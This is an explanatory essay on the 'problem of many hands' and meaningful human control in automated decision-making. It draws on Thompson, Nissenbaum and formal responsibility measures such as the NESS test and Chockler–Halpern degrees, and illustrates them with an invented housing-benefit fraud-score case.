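# Meaningful human control and the problem of many hands in automated decision-making

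## What are the problem of many hands and meaningful human control?

The problem of many hands arises when people can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any single member of the group. Many writers also use the term more loosely, for the difficulty of finding out who is responsible when many people contributed. Meaningful human control is human control over an automated system that keeps the system's behaviour responsive to human reasons and keeps people responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extended the idea to self-driving cars and to decisions based on machine learning.

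Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make a decision about a person, or to recommend one to an official, doctor or manager. For example, algorithms decide whom a health care programme enrols automatically and which job adverts a job seeker sees online (*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, 2022). Some systems act alone, while others pass their output to a human reviewer, who can approve, change or reject it before it takes effect.

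### Who contributes to one decision

An automated decision usually has years of human work behind it. Some people gave their data, knowingly or not, and others collected, processed and sold it. A developer (the organisation that builds a system) trained a model on that data and tested it. Often another firm connected the model to other software. A deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) bought the system and chose its settings. The deployer's staff act on its output, and somebody maintains it. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, describes much of this history and points out that it involves "many things" as well as many hands, so a sensor, a database and an interface can fail together even though each works on its own.

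The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) includes regulators, resellers and policy makers among the people whose mistakes together lead to a technological accident. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* even considers whether the people subject to a decision share responsibility for it, since the algorithm uses data about their past behaviour. This seems strained as a claim about blame, because a person's records may shape a decision about her without her having any say in their use.

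### What "responsible" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "responsible", which covers at least six different relations between a person and a harm. An ordinary accident illustrates the differences. A small child knocks over a jug of water in a café. A waiter sees the puddle and has time to mop it up, but walks past. A customer slips and breaks her wrist.

| Relation | What it means | Who it fits in the café |
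|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Doing something, or failing to do something, that helps bring the harm about | The child, and the waiter too |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame for a fault one could have avoided | The waiter |
| Answerability | Owing those affected an explanation and a justification, whether or not one deserves blame | The manager on duty, whom the customer can ask why the water stayed on the floor |
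| Accountability | A duty, attached to a role, to report to some body that can judge and impose consequences | The manager again, whose job includes reporting accidents to the owner |
| Liability | A legal or moral duty to compensate or bear a penalty | The owner, who pays the hospital bill although she was at home that day |
| Forward-looking responsibility | A duty to see to it that something happens or does not happen | Whoever has to check the floor every hour from tomorrow |

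A person can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. Young children, for example, cause things before they have the capacities that moral responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* also describes a competent adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She clearly caused the explosion, but it is far from clear that she is to blame for it.

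Liability and blame can be separated just as easily, and this separation is probably more important for automated systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislator can therefore make somebody pay compensation without finding anybody at fault. But they warn that punishing a person who lacked the relevant control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. *A Review of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and its Applications* (2023) claims that a human is always ultimately responsible for a decision that an algorithm influenced. A law or a contract can make this true for accountability and liability by appointing someone. Appointing a person does not put them at fault, so the claim still needs an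 argument when it is about blame.

Authors do not agree on what to call the different kinds of responsibility. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, in a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguish five normative meanings of responsibility. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern past events, while obligation and virtue concern the future. By virtue they mean the readiness to take on duties voluntarily and with judgement. The philosopher Gary Watson uses "accountability" for something closer to blame, the practice of making moral demands on one another and responding adversely when people fail to meet them. Coeckelbergh emphasizes answerability. He argues that discussions of responsibility tend to focus on who is responsible *for* a harm and neglect the person *to whom* somebody is responsible, who can rightly ask "Why?" and expect a human being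 to reply.

### The two conditions for blame

Philosophers usually state two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over what she did, or enough freedom in doing it. The knowledge condition, or epistemic condition, requires that she was aware of what she was doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually consider each condition necessary and the two together sufficient. Both go back to Aristotle, who held that an action must originate in the agent and that the agent must not act in ignorance. Some lists add free choice as a third condition, but one can just as well treat coercion as a loss of control.

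The encyclopedia illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on the wall of the gym where he works. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he caused the injury but does not seem blameworthy for it. To be blameworthy, he might have to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and the fact that he could do something else. Philosophers disagree about each of these. On consequences, some require John to have believed that this very kind of injury might follow, while others think it enough if he believed that someone might come to harm. Most formulations require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

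Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. If John threw away the operating booklet unread when the gym hired him, or ignored a sign above the button, his ignorance may be his own fault, and most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse a person. They disagree about how far back this reasoning reaches. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John deserves blame for his ignorance only if he threw the booklet away knowing that this was wrong and what it might lead to. If he was ignorant then as well, we have to look for an earlier act that he knew was wrong, and there may not be one. This argument would excuse a great deal of ordinary carelessness. Its critics answer with cases such as a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She still seems blameworthy, even though the allergy was not on her mind when she served the food.

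The dispute may sound remote, but many faults in automated decision-making look a lot like unread booklets.

### An invented example: the housing benefit

The following example is invented. An agency pays housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent, and it uses a computed fraud score to pick out payments to stop. Five contributors stand behind one of its decisions:

1. A data supplier sends outdated income records.
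2. The developer never tested its fraud score on people with irregular incomes.
3. An integrator, the firm that connected the score to the agency's own software, dropped the warning that data is missing.
4. The agency's director set the cut-off low, so that even a modest score leads to a proposal to stop the payment.
5. A caseworker, who has four minutes for each file, confirmed the stop without opening the file.

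The tenant in question has an irregular income and has committed no fraud. She loses the payment, and then she loses her home.

A post on the Blog of the APA (2023) notes that in such situations it is difficult to make a clear case against either the institution that deployed the system or the team that developed it, though it is tempting to blame them. The two conditions show where the difficulty lies.

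Each of the five controlled only part of the process. The developer could have changed the score but had no say in the cut-off. The director determined roughly how many people the system would flag, but not which ones. The caseworker could have rescued this tenant, but could not change the records or the score that would put the next one at risk. Distance in time makes matters worse. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the designers of an automated decision-making system fix in advance how it will decide and rarely see its effect on the people affected, which may come years later.

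Control can also be divided among people when no computer is involved. *Being implicated*, a philosophical paper on guilt and indignation over outcomes, describes a man whose leg is trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passersby hear him, each unaware of the others, and all walk on because the site is dirty and the weather unpleasant. Lifting the beam and saving him would have taken two of them. Since the other two walked on, each can truthfully say that her own help would not have saved him. Indignation at all three still seems right. So lacking control over an outcome does not by itself settle whether a person is to blame for it, and the developer or the caseworker would need to say more than "I could not have prevented it alone".

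The division of labour limits what people know at least as much. Aristotle's list of the things a person can be ignorant of includes the instrument she is using, but Coeckelbergh points out that neither Aristotle nor many of his successors included the people she is acting with. The integrator may not have known that the developer had skipped the test on irregular incomes, and so may not have known which tenants most needed the warning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three explanations for such ignorance. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk comes from the interaction of several firms' work and does not show until somebody uses the system.

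Working habits also contribute to the problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus's research, based on interviews with engineers, to support the view that building systems from separate modules can dilute responsibility, because people answer for the component they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. This way of working is understandable, but it may mean that nobody asks how an old income record affects an untested score.

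The housing-benefit example is a problem of many hands in the loose sense. It resembles the situation Dennis Thompson described in government, which *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* summarises as one where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for its results. The strict sense, as van de Poel and his co-authors define it, applies if none of the five people deserves blame for the loss of the tenant's home, but the agency or the five together can reasonably bear responsibility for it. Each of the five arguably did something careless and could be blamed for that, but it is much less clear whether any of them deserves blame for the loss of the home. The book also formulates a separate version of the problem for each of its five meanings of responsibility, which helps explain the common situation where someone is liable for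 a harm even though nobody is to blame for it.

### From many hands to human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why the natural remedy, putting a person in charge of every decision, is not sufficient for meaningful human control. The agency adopted this remedy by requiring a caseworker to confirm each decision to stop a payment. A person who is "in the loop", as people in the field call it, may be able to influence one part of a process while the parts that matter more morally lie outside her reach. She may also lack the information or the options to do anything useful, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Even someone whose deliberate actions make a substantial difference may lack meaningful control if she cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or does not understand what the system can and cannot do.

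The caseworker has little control over the decision. She cannot change the records or the cut-off, she no longer sees the missing-data warning, and four minutes give her little time to reconsider. She could still have opened the file, but it is hard to say how much she is to blame for not doing so, because the agency designed her job in a way that makes it easy to leave files closed.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must track the relevant human reasons and facts, and its results must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. The proposal combines control with responsibility, as does a principle from the weapons debate that they credit to the campaign group Article 36. That principle holds that humans should remain "in control of, and thus morally responsible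 for" the relevant decisions. The word "thus" implies that responsibility follows from control, which raises the question of whether securing control also settles who must answer for the decisions.

Meaningful human control can help establish who is responsible for a decision, but it does not always settle the question. Blame requires control and knowledge, and a person who understands a system and can direct it has gone a long way towards meeting both conditions. This reasoning works best for one person and one decision. Suppose the agency obtains current records, has the developer test the score properly, restores the warning and gives caseworkers enough time to read. The agency would have much more control over the system, but it would still be unclear which of the five owes the next tenant an explanation when something goes wrong. Responsibility can also be assigned without improving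 control. For example, a law could make the director accountable for every wrongful stop while the caseworker goes on confirming stops at four minutes a file.

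## Why is it hard to say who is responsible when many people contributed?

The problem of many hands gets its name from *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, an article about government by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980). The name alludes to "dirty hands", an older puzzle about politicians who may have to do things in office that would be wrong in private life. Writers on that puzzle tended to imagine a leader who gathers the facts, agonises and acts alone. *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a reprint of the article, points out that this picture leaves out most of how modern governments work.

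People usually respond to the problem by blaming either the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed looking at individuals instead and examining their excuses one at a time.

### Blaming the person at the top

Under the hierarchical model, whoever is highest in the chain of authority is responsible for an outcome. This is attractive because everybody knows whom to blame, and a leader who expects blame has a reason to supervise her staff. Thompson objects that leaders have only imperfect control over the people below them, and that government seldom runs along a single chain of command. In the housing-benefit example, the agency's director did not employ the people who never tested the score on irregular incomes, and perhaps nobody told her about the omission.

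Blaming the top can also cut an inquiry short. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) repeats his earlier description of a familiar ritual in which an official announces that he accepts full responsibility, the public feels that someone is in charge, and the official gains a reputation for courage. Debate about what the other officials did then dies down. In political organisations, the leader typically suffers few consequences.

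In the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, blame moved both up and down the company. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned and accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing, according to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*. Volkswagen's head in America, Michael Horn, told Congress that a couple of software engineers were to blame. But according to a later New York Times investigation cited in LSE's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021), the engineers had sought approval from top management from the beginning. Accepting responsibility can have personal consequences, as it did for Winterkorn, who lost his job, but his resignation did not establish who had approved the software.

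A person's present rank can also be a poor guide to what she did in the past. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, describes how Thompson judged Abe Beame, mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis. Thompson did not really blame Beame for the steps he had to take as mayor to control a crisis he had inherited. But Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, and Thompson gave him a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis. By the same reasoning, an engineer who released the untested fraud score is still responsible for releasing it after she joins another firm.

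### Blaming the organisation

Coeckelbergh points out that "collective responsibility" can mean either that each member of a group bears some responsibility or that the group itself does. Thompson criticizes the practice of blaming only the group, but he grants that it avoids blaming individuals unfairly and picks out the party best able to pay compensation and carry out reforms.

His main objection is that blaming only the organisation treats its members as all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. This conflicts with ordinary judgements that Thompson defends. Dobel lists several, for example that people who fought a policy are less responsible than those who pushed for it, and that people with more knowledge or resources are more responsible than those with less. If a second caseworker had written to the director about the four-minute limit, it would seem wrong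 to treat her like her silent colleagues. The burden of punishing an organisation also falls on its members in the end, and individual officials have to carry out any reforms that follow.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Thompson accepts fining organisations or condemning their behaviour as long as the response does not stop there. Stopping there also becomes riskier as the group grows. Coeckelbergh considers an algorithm that picks up a bias in the English language, for which all English speakers, past and present, may seem to share responsibility. Thompson warns that when everyone is responsible for a problem, no one is likely to do anything about it.

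### Testing individual excuses

Under Thompson's own approach, an official is morally responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions are a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson, as quoted by Dobel, calls the causal condition "deliberately weak". A person meets it if the outcome would not have happened but for what she did or failed to do. This makes her one cause among many, but not responsible for the whole outcome. How responsible she is then depends on the degree of her ignorance or compulsion.

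The most common excuse in large organisations is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". It is often true, because one employee can easily replace another. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that accepting this excuse would leave nobody responsible. Suppose the caseworker who stopped the tenant's payment says that any colleague would have confirmed it too. If that excuses her because a colleague would have been responsible instead, the colleague could say the same about the next colleague, and so on. Thompson therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient action been present. Without the colleagues who were ready to step in, the tenant would have kept her payment unless this caseworker confirmed the stop, so the caseworker's confirmation is a cause. Philosophers have since developed formal versions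 of such tests.

The argument shows that being replaceable is not a complete excuse, but replaceability may still matter. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, treat it as one factor in how people judge responsibility. Their model simulates alternative scenarios to estimate how likely a different outcome would have been if someone else had been in the person's place. A better version of the excuse is that someone else would have done worse. A person who stays in a bad job for this reason admits that she is a cause but claims that she was right to stay, and others can check that justification.

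Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson holds that ignorance does not excuse her if she should have known that the kind of mistake her subordinate made was probable, even if she could not have foreseen that this particular subordinate would make this particular mistake. He applies this to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Some of the agencies' own analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities, so even executives who were unaware of it do not seem to have an excuse.

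This standard fits automated decisions well, because somebody can often estimate their error rate in advance. Suppose the housing agency scores 10,000 tenants, of whom 100 are committing fraud. At the director's low cut-off, the score flags 80 of the 100 and also 5% of the 9,900 honest tenants, which is 495 people. So about 86% of the 575 people it flags are honest. The director can know in advance that hundreds of honest tenants will be flagged, and that caseworkers with four minutes a file will fail to catch many of these errors, so she is not excused by being unable to know which tenants will be affected.

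Officials who claim compulsion usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who has to throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Such a person still makes a choice, and we should judge it against the realistic alternatives. For example, American regulators perhaps had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to require more spending on safety. The caseworker did not choose her four-minute limit, but within it she could perhaps have opened the file, marked the case as doubtful or complained about the limit. How much blame she deserves depends on how difficult or risky those options would have been for her.

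### Five versions of the problem

Thompson's tests are mostly about blame. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, uses the strict definition, which covers more than blame. Under this definition, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, a problem of many hands exists when the group can fairly bear responsibility for the outcome but no single member can. A harm for which not even the group is responsible does not qualify. The housing agency could have some of the book's five versions of the problem without the others.

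The problem arises for blameworthiness if the agency deserves blame for the loss of the tenant's home but each individual has a good excuse. It arises for accountability, in the book's sense of roughly a duty to account for what happened, if the agency owes the tenant an account that no particular person has to give. This could happen even if somebody is clearly to blame, because that person may work for a supplier the tenant has never heard of. It arises for liability if the agency has to pay compensation and no individual does, which many people would consider satisfactory.

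The other two versions of the problem can exist before anyone is harmed. In the obligation version, the agency ought to keep its income records current, but this is nobody's job. In the virtue version, the agency as a whole can be expected to show care for its tenants, but no one in it is willing to take up a concern outside her own duties. A manager can quickly fix the obligation version, at least on paper, by giving someone the job. It is hard to see how she could assign virtue, since the book defines it as taking on duties voluntarily.

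The liability version raises the question of whether such a gap is always bad. An earlier paper, *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011), defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic, and argues that whether it is depends on why we want to distribute responsibility. If the aim is to compensate the tenant, the agency's money is as good as the director's, but a payment from the agency's budget may do little to protect the next tenant.

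### Three difficulties under one name

The phrase "many hands" covers three separate difficulties: missing evidence, valid excuses, and a harm greater than the individual faults combined. They can occur in the same case, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Sometimes somebody is responsible, but outsiders lack the evidence to find out who. Van Hees's *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design* describes a research project that assumes certain individuals are responsible and looks for a procedure that would reveal them when evidence is scarce or expensive to gather. Sometimes investigators add to the difficulty. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Its report blamed a "failure of imagination" and stated that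 "information was not shared". Thompson objects that nobody can tell from such sentences who failed to share the information, or which jobs to redesign to prevent it from happening again.

A complete record of events would not help if the contributors have valid excuses. Suppose all five contributors to the housing decision had worked with reasonable care, and the tenant lost her payment through an unlucky combination of their decisions. An investigator could reconstruct every step and still find nobody to blame. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void, in which the actions of several people lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. They distinguish it from fragmented responsibility, where at least some of the people responsible are responsible for different features of the outcome. The original housing-benefit example looks more like fragmentation. The developer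 can answer for the untested score and the caseworker for the unopened file, but neither of these failures is the same as the loss of the home.

Finally, a harm can seem too large for the faults behind it. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the crash of a passenger plane on Mount Erebus, which other philosophers have discussed as possible examples. Some individuals were responsible for these disasters, but on leading theories their joint responsibility does not seem to cover all of the harm.

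The claim that some blame goes unassigned when many people contribute to a harm assumes that blame should add up to the size of the harm, which is questionable. A driver who glances at her phone and kills a pedestrian has done what many drivers do without hurting anyone, and people do not usually conclude that someone else must answer for part of the death. If blame depends on how badly a person behaved, small faults can cause a disaster without leaving any blame unassigned. Victims would still need compensation and, as Da Silva notes, there would still be an understandable desire for somebody to face a sanction or apologise.

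### Describing the harm more narrowly

Thompson argued in 2014 that we often fail to find a responsible person because we describe the outcome too broadly. His main example is the explosion on a BP drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. Perhaps no individual counts as the cause of "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but it is easier to find someone responsible for failing to take the usual safety precautions at the well. A presidential commission traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes by BP and two other companies, Halliburton and Transocean. Those at fault included supervisors who ignored early warnings that important equipment might fail.

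The same approach works for the housing agency. It is not obvious who is responsible for the tenant losing her home, but narrower descriptions of what went wrong can be traced to particular people: nobody opened the file, nobody tested the score on irregular incomes, and the cut-off would flag hundreds of honest people. Narrower descriptions also help an investigator know what to look for, so they are useful when evidence is missing as well as when excuses are doubtful.

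Thompson concedes that even after we have blamed everyone as far as is fair, the outcome is worse than the sum of what they did. Blaming the people who designed the organisation does not solve this, because there were usually many of them too, and those who knew about its defects may not have been the ones with the power to fix them. He therefore proposes appointing particular people in advance to oversee an organisation's design.

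The concession is important because a narrow description can answer a different question from the one the tenant is asking. She wants to know why she lost her home, and a list of five smaller faults only partly explains that.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. She identified four barriers to holding anyone accountable for such harms.

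The first barrier to assigning responsibility is the problem of many hands. Teams of programmers, designers and testers build a system, often from parts that other companies wrote, and other staff operate it. The second barrier is bugs, or faults in the software. Programmers commonly regard some bugs as inevitable, which makes it easy to treat the harm they cause as bad luck. A third barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. A clerk who tells a customer that "the computer made a mistake" is blaming something that cannot be held responsible, and the conversation often ends there. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim property rights in their programs, but their licences disclaim responsibility for the damage the programs do.

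These barriers work in different ways. Blaming the computer mostly hides evidence, because people stop looking for whoever wrote or chose the program. Saying that bugs are inevitable is an excuse, and Thompson's test for ignorance suits it well. Nobody can foresee every fault, but a company that knows faults are probable can test for the dangerous ones. Ownership without liability can protect a firm even when there is no excuse or missing evidence, because a contract can spare the firm from paying when it is plainly at fault.

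### What machine learning changes

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, argued that machine learning raises new difficulties for each of the four barriers. More people contribute, because a model depends on those who collected and labelled its data as well as those who wrote its code. Ownership now extends to data and trained models, which a company can withhold from outside inspectors. People may also be more tempted to blame the computer when its output looks like a judgement about a person.

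Bugs probably change the most. In ordinary software, a bug is a departure from what the programmer intended. A model that learns from data will make some mistakes even when its code works as intended, because it relies on statistical patterns that do not hold for everyone. The 495 honest tenants in the calculation above would be accused even if the code had no errors. This makes it easier to excuse the harm as inevitable, but the excuse can also be weaker than it is for an ordinary bug, which nobody chooses, because somebody chose the cut-off that determined how many honest people the agency would accuse.

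The way companies now buy and sell AI also affects the problem of many hands, because contributors may know little about one another. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes systems that depend on several organisations passing data to one another while the system runs. Each organisation can see its immediate suppliers and customers but may know little about anyone further along the chain. The paper calls the point where this view ends the "accountability horizon". The data supplier in the housing-benefit example may know that an integrator buys its records but not that a benefits agency uses them to decide to stop payments.

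Dividing work among many contributors can separate control from knowledge. Suppose a developer offers a general-purpose model as an online service, and thousands of firms build products on it. The developer can change the model for all of them at once, but it may not know that a government agency uses one of the products to decide who keeps their housing benefit. The agency knows how the product is used but can't change the model. If the developer doesn't know, neither party has both the control and the knowledge that blame requires, at least for faults in the model itself.

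Whether ignorance excuses a developer depends on why it does not know how its model is used. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download usually cannot see how people use it or take it back. A developer that runs the model on its own computers receives every request and could in principle learn a good deal about its uses. It may have a good reason not to look, such as its customers' privacy, or it may prefer not to find out. On Thompson's test, deliberate ignorance does not excuse it. Even if the developer did not know about the housing agency in particular, it could be at fault for providing no warnings or tests for decisions about benefits if it should have known that customers were likely to use the model for them.

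The engineers who build these systems often see their duties more narrowly. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, or that they had the power to act on them. Some thought this work belonged to the person before or after them in the chain. Such interviews cannot establish how often harm results, but they suggest how the obligation version of the problem could arise without bad intentions, since each engineer may reasonably believe that someone else is checking.

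The strict definition of the problem is also hard to apply to supply chains, because it requires a collective that can bear responsibility. The housing agency is an organised group, but the agency, the developer, the integrator and the data supplier together are not. Van de Poel and his co-authors allow for "occasional collections", groups without a common aim whose members can reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. Four firms linked by contracts might qualify if they know about one another and could agree on who tests what. Beyond the accountability horizon, this is much less reasonable to expect, since a firm can hardly organise with companies it has never heard of. The tenant may then have neither an individual nor a collective to hold responsible, which is worse than the situation the strict definition describes.

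## Can each contributor's responsibility be calculated?

Thompson held that an official can be a cause of an outcome even if a colleague would have done the same in her place. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have turned this idea into exact tests. Some tests only sort people into causes and non-causes, while others give each person a score for responsibility. The scores show what a judgement about responsibility depends on, but they are a poor guide to how much blame anyone deserves.

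Any calculation needs a rule that connects what people did with what happened, and the rules used here are simplified. In this example, each of the five contributors to the housing decision either lapses or takes care, and the tenant wrongly loses her payment if at least three lapse. No investigator could derive such a rule from a real case file, but it is simple enough to show how the tests differ.

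### The but-for test and the NESS test

Under the but-for test, an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose all five contributors lapse. Without the developer's lapse, the other four would still have been more than enough to produce the harm, so under the test the developer did not cause it. The same is true of each of the other contributors, so under the test nobody caused the tenant to lose her payment.

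The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, avoids this result. An action passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that action. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, illustrate the test with three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three do. Each walker belongs to a pair that was strong enough to lift it but would have failed without her, so each helped cause the rescue.

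In the housing-benefit example, the lapses of the data supplier, the developer and the integrator are together enough to cause the harm, but no two of them are, so all three count as causes. The same is true of other groups of three that include the director and the caseworker, so all five contributors count as causes.

The NESS test can also count too many people as causes. Braham and van Hees describe an assassin who poisons a victim while a second assassin waits, planning to shoot only if there has been no poisoning. The second assassin never fires, but his plan was enough to ensure the victim's death, so he counts as a cause if we apply the test to plans. The same is true of a colleague who would have confirmed the tenant's file if the caseworker had not. The remedy is to apply the test to what people actually did, in the order they did it. The colleague never touched the file, so she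 did not cause the loss.

### Degrees of responsibility

Five people who all pass the NESS test may still seem to differ in how much they mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility to capture this. It is 0 for a person who is not a cause and 1/(1+k) for anyone else, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on her alone.

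Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of the six votes for him is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

In the housing-benefit example, a contributor is decisive when exactly three people lapse and she is one of them. If all five lapse, two of the others would have to take care before she became decisive, so k is 2 and her degree of responsibility is 1/3.

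| Lapses that occur | Who passes the but-for test | Who passes the NESS test | Degree of each person who lapsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Nobody | All five | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Four | Nobody | All four | 1/2 | 2 |
| Three | All three | All three | 1 | 3 |

These degrees are not shares of a whole, because their row totals do not all equal 1. A degree of 1/3 does not mean that the developer should pay a third of the tenant's loss or feel a third of the guilt.

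Each person's degree of responsibility also falls as more people are careless. If the data supplier and the integrator had been careful, the remaining three would each have degree 1. Because those two were careless as well, all five have degree 1/3, although the other three behaved no differently. This makes sense if the number measures how much the outcome depended on one person, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also suggest using it to check whether a computer system can survive the failure of a part. A low number is reassuring in that case, but less so when it is low because more people were careless.

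American tort law often does not reduce a wrongdoer's responsibility when somebody else also caused the injury. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this as a standard principle. Suppose two children's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under this principle the owner can recover the full $100 from one child if the other has no money.

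The rule that any three lapses are enough also leaves out the fact that no payment stops until a caseworker confirms it. A better rule is that the harm requires the caseworker's confirmation and at least two of the four earlier lapses. If all five occur, the caseworker's degree of responsibility is 1, because the tenant would have kept her payment if the caseworker had refused. Each of the others gets 1/3, because two of the other earlier lapses would have to be removed before theirs became decisive. The caseworker's degree is three times that of the director who set the cut-off, simply because the agency made her confirmation the only indispensable step.

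*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the degree of responsibility because it depends only on the smallest group through which a person could have mattered, and not on how many such groups she belongs to. It proposes using the Shapley value instead, a game-theory method for dividing the result of joint work. One imagines the contributors joining in every possible order and counts how often each person's arrival changes the outcome. Under the second rule, the caseworker's arrival changes it in 3/5 of the orders and each of the others' in 1/10.

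These numbers add up to 1 only because the Shapley value always divides a fixed total. This does not show that there was a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. Braham and van Hees mention that Michael Zimmerman has argued against thinking of moral responsibility as a fixed total, and ordinary judgement seems to support him. When two people each fire a fatal shot, we do not think either is only half as responsible as he would have been alone.

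Chockler and Halpern also allow some contributions to weigh more than others. A person's degree of responsibility is her own weight divided by the sum of her weight and the total weight of the lightest set of other changes that would make her decisive. Suppose that under the original rule of three lapses out of five, the director's lapse has weight 3 and every other lapse has weight 1. The director's degree is 3/5 and everyone else's is still 1/3. This looks fairer to the caseworker, but before the calculation began, someone had to decide that the cut-off was three times as important as any other lapse.

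The results depend even more on the choice of model. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) points out that an action can be a cause in one model but not in another, and that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. Braham and van Hees give the example of a neighbour who promised to water a plant and forgot. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so a model that includes her may have to count her as a cause. We leave her out because nobody expected her to water it.

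Such expectations can be wrong, and then the calculation hides the mistake. The list of five contributors omits the manager who gave caseworkers four minutes a file, so no formula applied to that list can assign her any responsibility. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility at a qualitative level. This is some reason to trust it for comparing people within a sensible model, but not to trust the exact fractions.

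### Whether a person could have avoided contributing

So far the calculations have only concerned causes. For moral responsibility, Braham and van Hees set three conditions:

1. The person's conduct resulted from a suitably autonomous choice.
2. Her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, which they judge by the NESS test.
3. She had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Their main contribution is an exact version of the third condition. They describe the situation as a game in which each person chooses one of several options, and the combination of everyone's choices determines the outcome. A combination of the others' choices is feasible if we could expect it from people who pursue their own aims. The *avoidance potential* of an option is the number of feasible combinations in which a person who takes that option does not help cause the harm.

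For example, suppose again that any three lapses are enough to cause the harm, and that two combinations are feasible for the caseworker's four colleagues: either all four lapse or only one does. If she confirms the file unread, she helps cause the harm in the first case, but in the second there are only two lapses and no harm. Confirming unread therefore has an avoidance potential of 1. If she opens the file and refuses to confirm, she contributes to the harm in neither case, so the avoidance potential is 2. She had an option with a higher avoidance potential than the one she took.

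This does not require that she could have saved the tenant. Under this rule, if all four others lapse, the tenant loses her payment whatever the caseworker does. Braham and van Hees defend this with the example of two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same time. The first sniper could not have prevented the death, because the second was determined to shoot. But the first could still have avoided being one of the killers, and this seems enough to hold him responsible.

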